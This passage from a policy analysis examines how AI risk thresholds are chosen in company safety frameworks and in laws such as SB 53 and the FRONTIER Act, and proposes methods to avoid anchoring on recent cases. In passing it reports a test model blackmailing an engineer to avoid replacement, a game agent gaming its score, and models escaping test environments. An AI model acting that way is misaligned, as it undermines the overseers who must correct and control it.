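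The content of Anthropic's revisions fits learning better than convenience alone. If convenience were the whole explanation, nearly every change should have made things easier for the company. Instead, it added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, lowered the severity at which novel weapons count in May 2026, and declared in November that a demanding threshold had been met. But Anthropic learned mostly from readers' questions, its own tests and imagined situations, and hardly at all from accidents.

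Competition explains the changes to safeguards better than the changes to thresholds. A company worried about falling behind has a reason to make its precautions depend on what its competitors do, as both Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but no obvious reason to change a threshold from "far beyond" COVID-19 to "comparable to" it.

Of the possible distortions, one caused by a frightening incident has the least support in this record, although an incident could have affected internal discussions without appearing in a changelog. The choice of baseline is a more serious concern. Anthropic uses its fastest period without AI help and OpenAI uses its pace in 2024, so an exceptional stretch of progress could raise either company's threshold for acceleration. Each company could test how much this matters by publishing its result for several reference periods. For Anthropic, the choice would matter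 only if its pace were more than double the baseline for some reasonable periods and not others.

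## How laws set their limits on compute, deaths and damage

A distorted threshold can last longer in a law than in a company's safety framework. Anthropic has sometimes rewritten a threshold within weeks of finding a problem with it. Legislators usually need months or years to change one, and other legislatures may copy it in the meantime.

AI laws use limits on compute and money to determine which developers they cover, and limits on deaths and damage to determine which dangers those developers have to deal with.

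### The compute limits and GPT-4

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was 10^23, a thousand times lower. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act, which set a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

The best-known model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had used, but Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The European limit is a little under half that estimate, and the American limit is almost five times the estimate. The drafters of both limits may have started from GPT-4, but these figures alone don't prove it.

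In its questions and answers about the AI Act, the European Commission explained that the EU's limit captured the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. This supports the connection, because officials knew that the limit would cover GPT-4. But they could still have chosen 10^25 for some other reason and checked afterwards which models it caught.

The link between the American limit and GPT-4 is only an inference, because the executive order doesn't mention GPT-4 or explain the figure of 10^26 FLOP. A common interpretation is that officials wanted reports on the next generation of models without burdening developers who had already released a model. The figure fits that aim, because no publicly known model had reached it when Biden signed the order.

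Both limits are whole powers of ten, which is too coarse for readers to infer much about where they came from. Suppose GPT-4 had used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times its estimated compute. It would still have been above the 10^25 limit and a little below the 10^26 limit, so neither group of drafters would have needed a different number. If it had used 2 × 10^26, both groups probably would have. The limits seem to depend on the rough size of the leading models in 2023, but not on the details of any one model. A law meant to cover the leading models has good reason to base its limit on their size, so this dependence isn't a sign of bias.

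The compute limits have quickly become less selective, though. In 2023, only one or two models were above the European limit. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 that it believed were above it. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Such counts are estimates, because many developers keep their training compute secret.

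Whether a compute limit should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If legislators want it to mark a fixed level of danger, it should fall as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, the illustrative rate in Anthropic's policy, developers in late 2026 could match a 10^26 FLOP model from late 2023 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's limit of 10^25 is more than double that, so it can be too high for this purpose. If legislators instead want to pick out a handful of leading developers, the limit should rise because those developers keep training larger models, and 10^25 can be too low.

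President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had started using its number.

### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made developers guard against "critical harms", such as weapons that caused mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It set no minimum number of deaths. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

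Later bills specified a number of casualties. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had almost the same limits. For a hearing on July 16, 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill's catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In its analysis for a hearing on September 11, the committee put the limits at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. Newsom signed the bill later that month.

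The word "deaths" in these summaries is misleading. SB 53 covers a risk of "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" in a single incident, so an explosion that killed 5 people and seriously injured 46 would be enough. The law's threshold is therefore lower than "deaths" suggests, and it isn't directly comparable to the death counts in forecasting questions.

Neither of the committee's summaries gives a reason for choosing 100 or 50. The September analysis lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. The drop from 100 to 50 isn't among them, because lowering the number broadened the bill.

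The stricter harm limit was probably not a reaction to an incident, since no AI accident that summer is known to have killed or seriously injured anything like 50 people. It may have been part of a bargain. Supporters of the bill had just lost independent audits and most of its maximum fine, which fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the stricter limit could have been a small consolation. But that is a guess, and the bill's opponents would not have asked for a lower number.

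The figures also don't seem to come from a careful calculation. In July the bill treated $1 billion of damage as equivalent to 100 people killed or injured, or $10 million each. By September the number of people had fallen to 50 and the damage was still $1 billion, so the rate was $20 million each. Anyone who had carefully worked out the first rate would have needed a reason to double it in two months.

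The effect of the change depends on how large AI disasters are likely to be. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, halving the death threshold doubles the expected number of disasters that count. With an exponent of 0.2, roughly what the prediction markets implied, it raises that number by only 15%, because most disasters that kill at least 50 people would kill at least 100. Legislators who had engineered pandemics in mind may have seen little reason to argue over whether the threshold should be 50 or 100.

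Other changes to the definition probably mattered more. In July a model counted as dangerous if it could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal had used an AI's advice to do $2 billion of damage to a power grid, the attack would have met the July definition but not the September one. The July version also covered the total harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the September version covered only the harm from a single incident, so an AI that stole $20 million a day for two months might never have passed the later limit.

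One of the changes in the September bill excluded falls in share value from the damage counted toward its $1 billion threshold. Eight months earlier, DeepSeek's sudden fame had caused technology shares to fall sharply. The drafters may have had that episode in mind or accepted a request from business groups. The exclusion was sensible because a falling share price is a poor measure of physical harm.

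The September analysis describes many vivid cases. In one, Anthropic told a model in a test that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model tried to blackmail the engineer. In another, researchers made a drug-discovery system look for poisons instead, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours. In a third, an AI playing a boat-racing game let its boat circle and catch fire because this scored more points than finishing the race. None of these cases injured anybody, so the number 50 could not have come from them. The committee used them to show that the dangers were real. This is what the bargaining account predicts, since it holds that vivid cases appear in speeches but do not determine the number.

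### Copied wording

Copying from earlier texts explains the numbers in these laws better than incidents do. The table shows the main American limits in order.

| Text | Compute limit | Harm limit | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 | No number | All above the compute limit |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | Mass casualties or $500 million | Those whose model cost over $100 million to train |
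| RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | 10^26 | 100 people or $1 billion | Those with over $100 million in training compute costs |
| SB 53, July 2025 | 10^26 | Over 100 people or $1 billion | All above the compute limit |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Over 50 people or $1 billion | Full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Over 50 people or $1 billion | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years |

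New York later amended the RAISE Act to match SB 53.

The executive order described a model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The same phrase appears in SB 53 and in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of advanced AI. The shared wording is better evidence of copying than the shared figure, because two legislatures could easily choose the same round number independently but are very unlikely to choose the same words by chance.

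The harm limit in the federal FRONTIER Act derives even more clearly from SB 53. Under SB 53, an AI's unsupervised conduct counts if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, "including theft by false pretense", had a human done it. The FRONTIER Act also includes theft by false pretense, an odd detail for a definition of catastrophe. The bill repeats SB 53's exclusions for publicly available information, lawful federal activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

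The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that an earlier draft, which Trahan wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte, would "elevate" leading state laws to nationwide standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk largely matched those in state laws.

If incidents were setting the limits, the limits should have changed as new incidents occurred. Between October 2023 and July 2026, the CrowdStrike failure crashed millions of computers, DeepSeek shook the stock market, and developers trained models well beyond GPT-4's size, but the compute limit stayed the same. The damage limit rose from $500 million to $1 billion, although a response to a scare should have lowered it. The number of people who must be harmed to meet the harm limit did fall once, but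 without an obvious cause.

Exact copies of an earlier bill's figures suggest that drafters adopted them deliberately. An earlier bill can also act as an anchor, but anchoring usually produces a number close to the anchor, not identical to it. Drafters had good reasons to copy the figures, because a company that operates in California and New York can then follow one definition, and a sponsor can tell nervous colleagues that another state already has the same law.

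Copying can mislead someone who sees 10^26 in five texts into taking it as the considered view of five groups of experts, when most of them may have relied on the first. Kuran and Sunstein's Dora made the same mistake when she treated her friends' alarm as independent judgments. Copying also can't explain where the original number came from. If recent events had distorted the 10^26 of 2023, every later bill that copied it would have repeated the error.

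The drafters of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act left out the executive order's lower limit for biological models. They also kept changing the financial limits, and the reasons for those changes are on record. The committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and it lists the later increase to $500 million among the concessions to opponents. The FRONTIER Act added a higher level for developers that must undergo outside assessments, of at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. Legislators seem to have bargained over the numbers that determined which developers had to comply and copied the rest.

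SB 53 covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the federal drafters of the FRONTIER Act added cyber weapons. By July 2026 Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model, and AI's growing skill at hacking was well known. Adding cyber weapons matches recent events much more closely than any of the bill's numbers do. It could be selection, but it could equally be learning, since the models had become better at hacking.

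The FRONTIER Act uses the number 50 only to define which risks count as catastrophic. Outside assessors then judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh those risks, considering how likely and how large both are. A model with a small chance of killing 60 people could pass this test if it was useful enough. The bill doesn't specify how small a chance is acceptable.

### Which numbers officials can revise

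A review clause can limit the harm from a badly chosen threshold only if it covers that threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider every year, starting by January 2027, whether to recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which contain the compute and revenue thresholds. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

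The July 2025 version would have let the state's attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, starting in 2027. Legislators removed this power by September, so the department can now only advise them.

The factors that the attorney general would have had to consider included similar thresholds in other laws, whether developers could tell in advance if the rules would apply to them, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could check it. Most of these concern consistency and convenience, as we would expect from the bargaining account. If the attorney general had found that smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the bill would have required a report to the legislature but forbidden the attorney general from applying the rules to them.

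*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, favoured compute over other measures of cost but recommended combining it with further criteria. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, which is a better measure of a company's ability to pay for safeguards than of danger. A small laboratory would have lighter duties than a large company with the same very capable model.

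The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the compute and financial limits. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, calls the bill's rulemaking power "narrow".

The rule that the official can raise the limit but not lower it fits badly with the bill's own criteria. The official must take account of advances in algorithms, which make smaller models more dangerous and are a reason to lower the limit. Suppose that in 2028 a developer matches the most dangerous model of 2026 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The official would have to wait for Congress to lower the limit to cover the new model. If the original limit of 10^26 was too high, the official could only keep it or raise it further.

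The bill partly offsets this problem by counting compute from later training as well as the original run. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would exceed the limit. This is useful because developers now do much of their training after the original run.

Like the review in SB 53, this one leaves out the harm limit. That may be reasonable, because how many deaths make a catastrophe is a question of values, which elected legislators arguably should answer themselves. Facts about algorithms and chips change every year, and officials can keep up with them more easily than legislators can. But a legislature that never explained why it chose 50 deaths will find it hard to tell when that number should change.

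### Self-improving AI

Recent events influenced the proposals of late 2026 much more visibly. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes the order as a response to alarm over rogue AI incidents and notes that it revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

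On November 18, the agencies recommended letting the state set minimum safety standards, order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and to growing concern about companies' efforts to have AI build new AI.

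The shutdown proposal is older than those incidents. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. In July 2025 the committee proposed that developers only disclose whether they could do so. A year later, after the incidents, the state returned to something like the original idea. The incidents seem to have changed what was politically possible more than what legislators wanted. This fits Birkland's account, in which disasters create openings for groups that already had a plan.

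The cap on self-improvement resembles a different event, METR's newly published assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, summarised METR's finding as a doubling in the pace of improvement within a year. About two weeks after that issue, on November 19, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act with a new category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) traces the fear of imminent catastrophe to the report on Anthropic, and says that similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI added to that fear.

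The committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 had already mentioned that an advanced AI could build its own successor, in a process that might sustain itself, but the final bill had no separate category for this danger. METR's findings therefore seem to have affected when legislators acted and which danger they chose. That could be selection, but the learning account explains it just as well. METR's report measured, with stated uncertainty, what legislators wanted to regulate, and they would have been careless to ignore it.

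The incidents that California cites are harder to interpret. Dozens of incidents are better evidence than a single case, but this count, like other incident counts, lacks a denominator. It may also have risen because OpenAI and Anthropic had started looking for such events and reporting them publicly.

So far, none of these proposals has a prominent number that could be too high or too low. In its announcement, California asks for the power to cap self-improvement but doesn't propose a level. The draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they use to develop models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the strongest of the three main federal bills, but object that most of its measures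 wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

Officials who had to choose those bounds would be very prone to anchoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that metrics for self-improvement and loss of control did not yet exist. A factor of 2 would be the easiest number to choose, because it appears in Anthropic's policy and in the coverage of METR's report. It might be a sensible choice, but Anthropic uses it to decide when to add safeguards, while a legislature would use it to decide how fast a company may develop AI. The rate that justifies closer monitoring may differ from the rate at which development should stop.

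The baseline would matter as much as the multiplier, as it does in Anthropic's policy. A cap of twice the pace of 2025, when progress sped up, would let companies go much faster than a cap of twice the pace of earlier years.

Some advocates suggest limiting the share of a company's computing power used for research and development. That would be easier to measure, although companies could reclassify their work. A regulator might still set the limit just below the share a leading company last reported.

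On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). With a moratorium, legislators don't have to choose a rate, but they must still define what counts as self-improving. Almost every leading developer already uses AI in its research, so that definition will determine which developers the moratorium covers, as a numerical threshold does in other laws.

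The statistician Nate Silver predicted in November, with medium confidence, that the politics of AI would shift very quickly after one major AI failure in banking or aviation. If he is right, legislators might choose the missing numbers in the weeks after a failure, while they were still thinking about its death toll or financial losses.

### Two older limits

A British limit on industrial risk came from one case but was proposed for industrial sites in general. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace risks, proposed that a site's risk should be considered intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people was more than 1 in 5,000 a year. If 100 separate sites were each exactly at this limit, one such accident would be expected every 50 years.

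The figures go back to Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where thousands of people lived beside oil, gas and chemical plants. The regulator published studies of the danger in 1978 and 1981, and later based its criterion on the level of risk that society had been prepared to tolerate there. In 2001, after the island's liquefied gas terminal had closed, officials were applying this judgment about one unusual place to sites all over the country.

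Canvey Island was a convenient case to generalise from because a study had already examined its risks in detail, not because a famous disaster had frightened people into choosing a number. A reference case can therefore persist because somebody once did the calculations, even if nobody remembers it vividly. The result may still be wrong, since people's tolerance of risk may have changed and Canvey's residents may never have had much choice.

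The British criterion and SB 53 both use the number 50, but they have no known connection and use it differently. The British criterion counts only deaths and sets a maximum frequency, so it is a complete risk threshold. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, and it refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" instead of giving a frequency. An engineer could calculate whether a chemical plant met the British criterion, but an AI developer has no similar way to calculate whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of 51 deaths is "material".

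American banking law is a closer comparison because it used an asset threshold to determine which companies had to comply. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which imposed stricter supervision on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The crisis explains why Congress set a threshold, but not why it chose $50 billion. Lehman Brothers had about $639 billion in assets when it collapsed, and Washington Mutual had about $307 billion. If the drafters had anchored on these famous failures, they would probably have chosen a much higher threshold.

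Congress did not link the $50 billion threshold to inflation or to the size of the banking system, and the figure stayed the same for eight years. Barney Frank, one of the law's two main sponsors, came to think it was too low. In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which rules to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Adjusting the original threshold for inflation alone would have raised it to only about $58 billion.

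The increase had some basis in experience, since many regional banks had simple businesses and little connection with the dangers of 2008. It also followed years of lobbying by banks just above or below the line. In 2015, as Silicon Valley Bank approached $50 billion in assets, its chief executive asked the Senate for a higher threshold. Experience and lobbying could each explain the increase, so we can't tell from the revision which was responsible.

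Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. It had about $209 billion in assets, more than four times the old $50 billion threshold but below the new one. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that lighter rules after 2018 had contributed to weak supervision. Keeping the old threshold might not have saved the bank, though, because total assets were a poor measure of what made it fragile. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large to be fully insured by the government.

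## Setting thresholds without relying on the latest case

A committee that doesn't want to base a threshold on the last accident or law can calculate it from expected harm, question experts in a way meant to limit anchoring, tie the threshold to an index, or decide in advance when and why it may change. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on people who set AI thresholds, so the evidence for them comes from worked examples, arithmetic and experiments on other kinds of judgment.

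### Working back from expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, has the most detailed derivation of AI thresholds. They find companies' thresholds poorly justified. They also object that companies often apply them using private tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether two companies' thresholds are equally strict.

In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated its model High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic chose to withhold its model, although its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that anyone can check, with companies free to be stricter.

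One method calculates the yearly harm from each type of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. It subtracts the harm without the AI model from the harm with it, then adds up the differences for ten types of attack. It multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model: 1 for public access through the developer's servers, 2 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and close to zero if only the developer's staff can use it.

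For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. A model like Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts, and these succeed 60% of the time, the model's success rate in the simulation. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion, which raises the total to $112 billion. Across all ten types of attack, public access to the model adds $67.9 billion a year.

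The result depends heavily on the success rate. Anterola and colleagues also estimated this rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, which gave 8.4% instead of 60%. They report the sevenfold gap as an open question. At 8.4%, the extra harm from ransomware would be $1.7 billion. The result also depends on who benefits from AI. If existing attackers also succeeded 60% of the time, the extra harm would be $32 billion.

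The calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other crimes that need little skill, and Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature there. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

They judge whether this much harm is acceptable by comparing it with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. To stay below that threshold, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows ($1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion). They estimate that releasing the model only to vetted customers would be enough, because it would add about $0.32 billion in harm. But they chose the release factors themselves, without measurements of how well vetting works, and they present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test.

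They propose a capability threshold of one complete simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. They justify it by the fact that no model before 2026 had managed this, and they state that it doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A threshold set at the level of skill where the extra harm passes $1 billion would be much lower, because by the same arithmetic a model that never completes the attack still adds about $49.9 billion in harm, mostly through low-skill crime.

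The proposed threshold is therefore set at a level two models had already reached three months before the paper came out. It matches a recent case, but for a good reason, since a first complete attack is informative and easy to check. Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how the test is run. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 40% chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues recommend fixing the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance.

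### Why biology has no number yet

The same paper declines to give a number for biological weapons. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody can check an estimate of how many people will try, how often they will succeed or how many will die. By contrast, an analyst can correct an estimate of ransomware attempts by comparing it with breach reports.

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of completing each to get the overall chance of success. AI may help greatly with one stage and still raise the overall chance very little. For example, if planning succeeds half the time and the remaining stages together succeed once in 1,000 attempts, advice that made planning always succeed would raise the overall chance only from 0.05% to 0.1%.

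Existing tests mostly measure planning and written knowledge. They reveal much less about the physical stages, which are currently the main obstacle but may become easier with laboratory automation. Anthropic has run trials closer to the whole process. In these, its models multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and then 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Its next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

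The paper instead specifies the evidence that a number would need, mainly expert estimates of how much AI helps at the physical stages. This is more useful than a precise figure without evidence. Meanwhile, companies will have to use their judgment to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

### Asking experts separately

Experts can anchor too, so the way a committee questions them matters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the evidence and gives a private estimate. The group then discusses the largest disagreements, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. Nobody has to agree or change their mind. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*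 (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, encourage critical thinking and share evidence.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this procedure with nine cybersecurity experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. Like the damages that jurors award, these quantities have no upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their study was not designed to test whether the procedure reduces anchoring.

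Private estimates prevent the first speaker from anchoring everyone else, but they don't remove the influence of a number that all the experts already have in mind. Suppose nine experts estimate how many deaths a typical ferry sinking causes. Each has an independent error of about 30 deaths, and a recent disaster has raised all their estimates by 20. Averaging reduces the independent error to about 10 (30 ÷ √9) but leaves the shared error at 20. A larger panel would reduce only the independent error further.

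Using several reference cases can help when everyone would otherwise be anchored to the same one. A committee could ask half its members, chosen at random, to begin with a sinking that killed 6 people and the other half with one that killed 300. If everyone then read the same records and the two halves still gave different answers, the gap would show how strongly the starting case was affecting them. It wouldn't show which answer was right, but it would give the committee reason not to trust either one very much.

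The cases also need to include failures. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines historical case studies with a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. Worms are self-spreading programs like WannaCry and NotPetya, which did enormous damage in 2017. Someone who studied only those two could learn how much damage a successful worm can do, but not how many worms fail.

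In a third technique, "consider the opposite", people give reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested it in 2000 with 60 German car experts. They showed the experts a used car, suggested it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked for a valuation. Some experts first had to argue against the suggested price, and the suggestion then influenced them much less. The large metastudy described earlier also found weaker anchoring after a debiasing intervention.

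These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over from used cars to risk thresholds, because a tolerable number of deaths has no market price. Someone who argues against a threshold of 60 deaths may think of good reasons for both 10 and 600. Asking for several estimates doesn't reliably remove the bias either, at least for AI models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* found that the benefit was inconsistent.

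Elicitation can also take a lot of time. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) warns of this for the Delphi technique, from which IDEA developed, and says that expert forecasts are especially weak for unprecedented events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that few experts understand both AI development and the dangers in question.

Some researchers therefore use AI models as the experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) points out that organisers can rerun such a panel while changing one input at a time. A committee could run the panel with and without the latest incident in its evidence, then compare the change in its answers with the change a statistical calculation would justify. This would be an inexpensive check for distortion if the AI panel reasoned well. But Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts were more certain than human ones and often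 gave lower estimates of quantities. AI models can also anchor very strongly when they know little about a subject.

### Limits that move with the models

With a relative limit, legislators don't have to choose a fixed level. They could cover the ten most capable models, for example, or every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one. Kumar and Manning forecast that more than 100 models will exceed the EU's fixed limit by the end of 2028. For a rule like the second one, their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

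A rule that sets the limit at a tenth of the largest model's training compute keeps the limit from becoming outdated by deliberately following the latest case. That suits a law meant to cover the leading developers, but not one meant to mark a level of danger, because a model doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. If the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be 5 × 10^25. If a company then trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the limit would jump to 10^27, and even the previous largest model would no longer be covered. Basing the limit on the fifth-largest model would make it less dependent on one exceptional case.

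Companies also use relative limits, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces several. One of Meta's thresholds concerns AI that can run scams from start to finish for much less than criminals charge on the black market. If criminals adopted AI and their price fell from $100,000 to $10,000, a model would have to be ten times cheaper to count as dangerous, so the threshold would become harder to cross just as AI-assisted crime became common.

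A percentage can also hide the amount of harm involved. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks matters much less than a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks, because sharks kill very few people. The paper recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms. It also warns that if developers count their competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

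Anterola and colleagues use a relative limit for AI that speeds up AI research, because they can't yet trace how this would cause harm. A company crosses their threshold if a model makes AI progress run at five times its normal rate for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index and take the normal rate from a fixed period, such as 2024. If that period kept moving forward, each year's faster progress would become the next year's normal, and a steady acceleration might never count as a break in the trend.

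They applied this to Mythos Preview and found that Anthropic's score on its own version of the index rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as normal, well short of five times. The scores alone can't show whether AI caused the speedup, so an auditor would also need to check for other causes, such as a sudden increase in computing power.

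The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework. Anterola and colleagues chose it because they think all three leading companies have implicitly accepted something at least as strict. If "several months" in OpenAI's wording means three, its threshold implies the same extra progress as Anthropic's doubling, because five times the normal rate for three months and twice the normal rate for a year each produce an extra year of progress. This comparison makes the companies' thresholds easier to relate to each other, but it gives no reason to think an extra year of progress is the right amount to worry about.

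### Reviewing on fixed dates

A committee can also limit the influence of the latest case by setting a date in advance for reviewing the threshold. It would publish the threshold, the reasons for it and the evidence that would change it, then collect new cases until the review. It would then repeat the calculation with all the cases, including those that attracted no attention.

Estimating risk on fixed dates removes an error that arises when an accident prompts the estimate. In the earlier example, the regulators estimated the accident rate as soon as they had seen one accident, and got 0.26 a year on average when the true rate was 0.10. If they had all waited exactly ten years and divided the number of accidents by ten, their average estimate would have been correct. But about a third would have seen no accidents, and would have needed other evidence to avoid estimating the risk at zero.

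Recording the reasons early makes an overreaction easier to recognise. After twenty years, the ferry regulator could have written that one more sinking in the following year would reduce the permitted fleet from 2,000 to 1,400. Anyone who proposed a fleet of 200 after the sinking would then have to explain what else had changed. Faulty software discovered on every ferry would be a good reason for the larger cut, unlike the number of television reports.

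The same record can also make it harder for people to loosen a threshold. But a company that can no longer move the threshold has more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk, so *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* suggests that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

*Global Cybercrime Damages*, by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), proposes a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists. The panel would periodically review signs that criminals were using AI, such as AI-written code in malware, and judge whether the added harm had crossed a threshold. Jackson and colleagues favour a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. An incident would change the estimate according to rules the analysts had already written down.

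Jackson and colleagues' introduction opens with two recent attacks. A criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations, and a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The cases explain the paper's urgency, but they can't have distorted its threshold, because it doesn't propose a single number.

The main drawback of fixed review dates is delay. In February 2026 no model had completed the simulated network attack, and by April two had. A committee that met every January would have waited nine months to respond. It could allow emergency reviews, but members would be most likely to want one right after a frightening incident. A reasonable compromise would be to let officials impose temporary safeguards at any time. These would expire at the next scheduled review, where the committee would decide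 whether to change the threshold itself.

### Do these methods only move the anchor?

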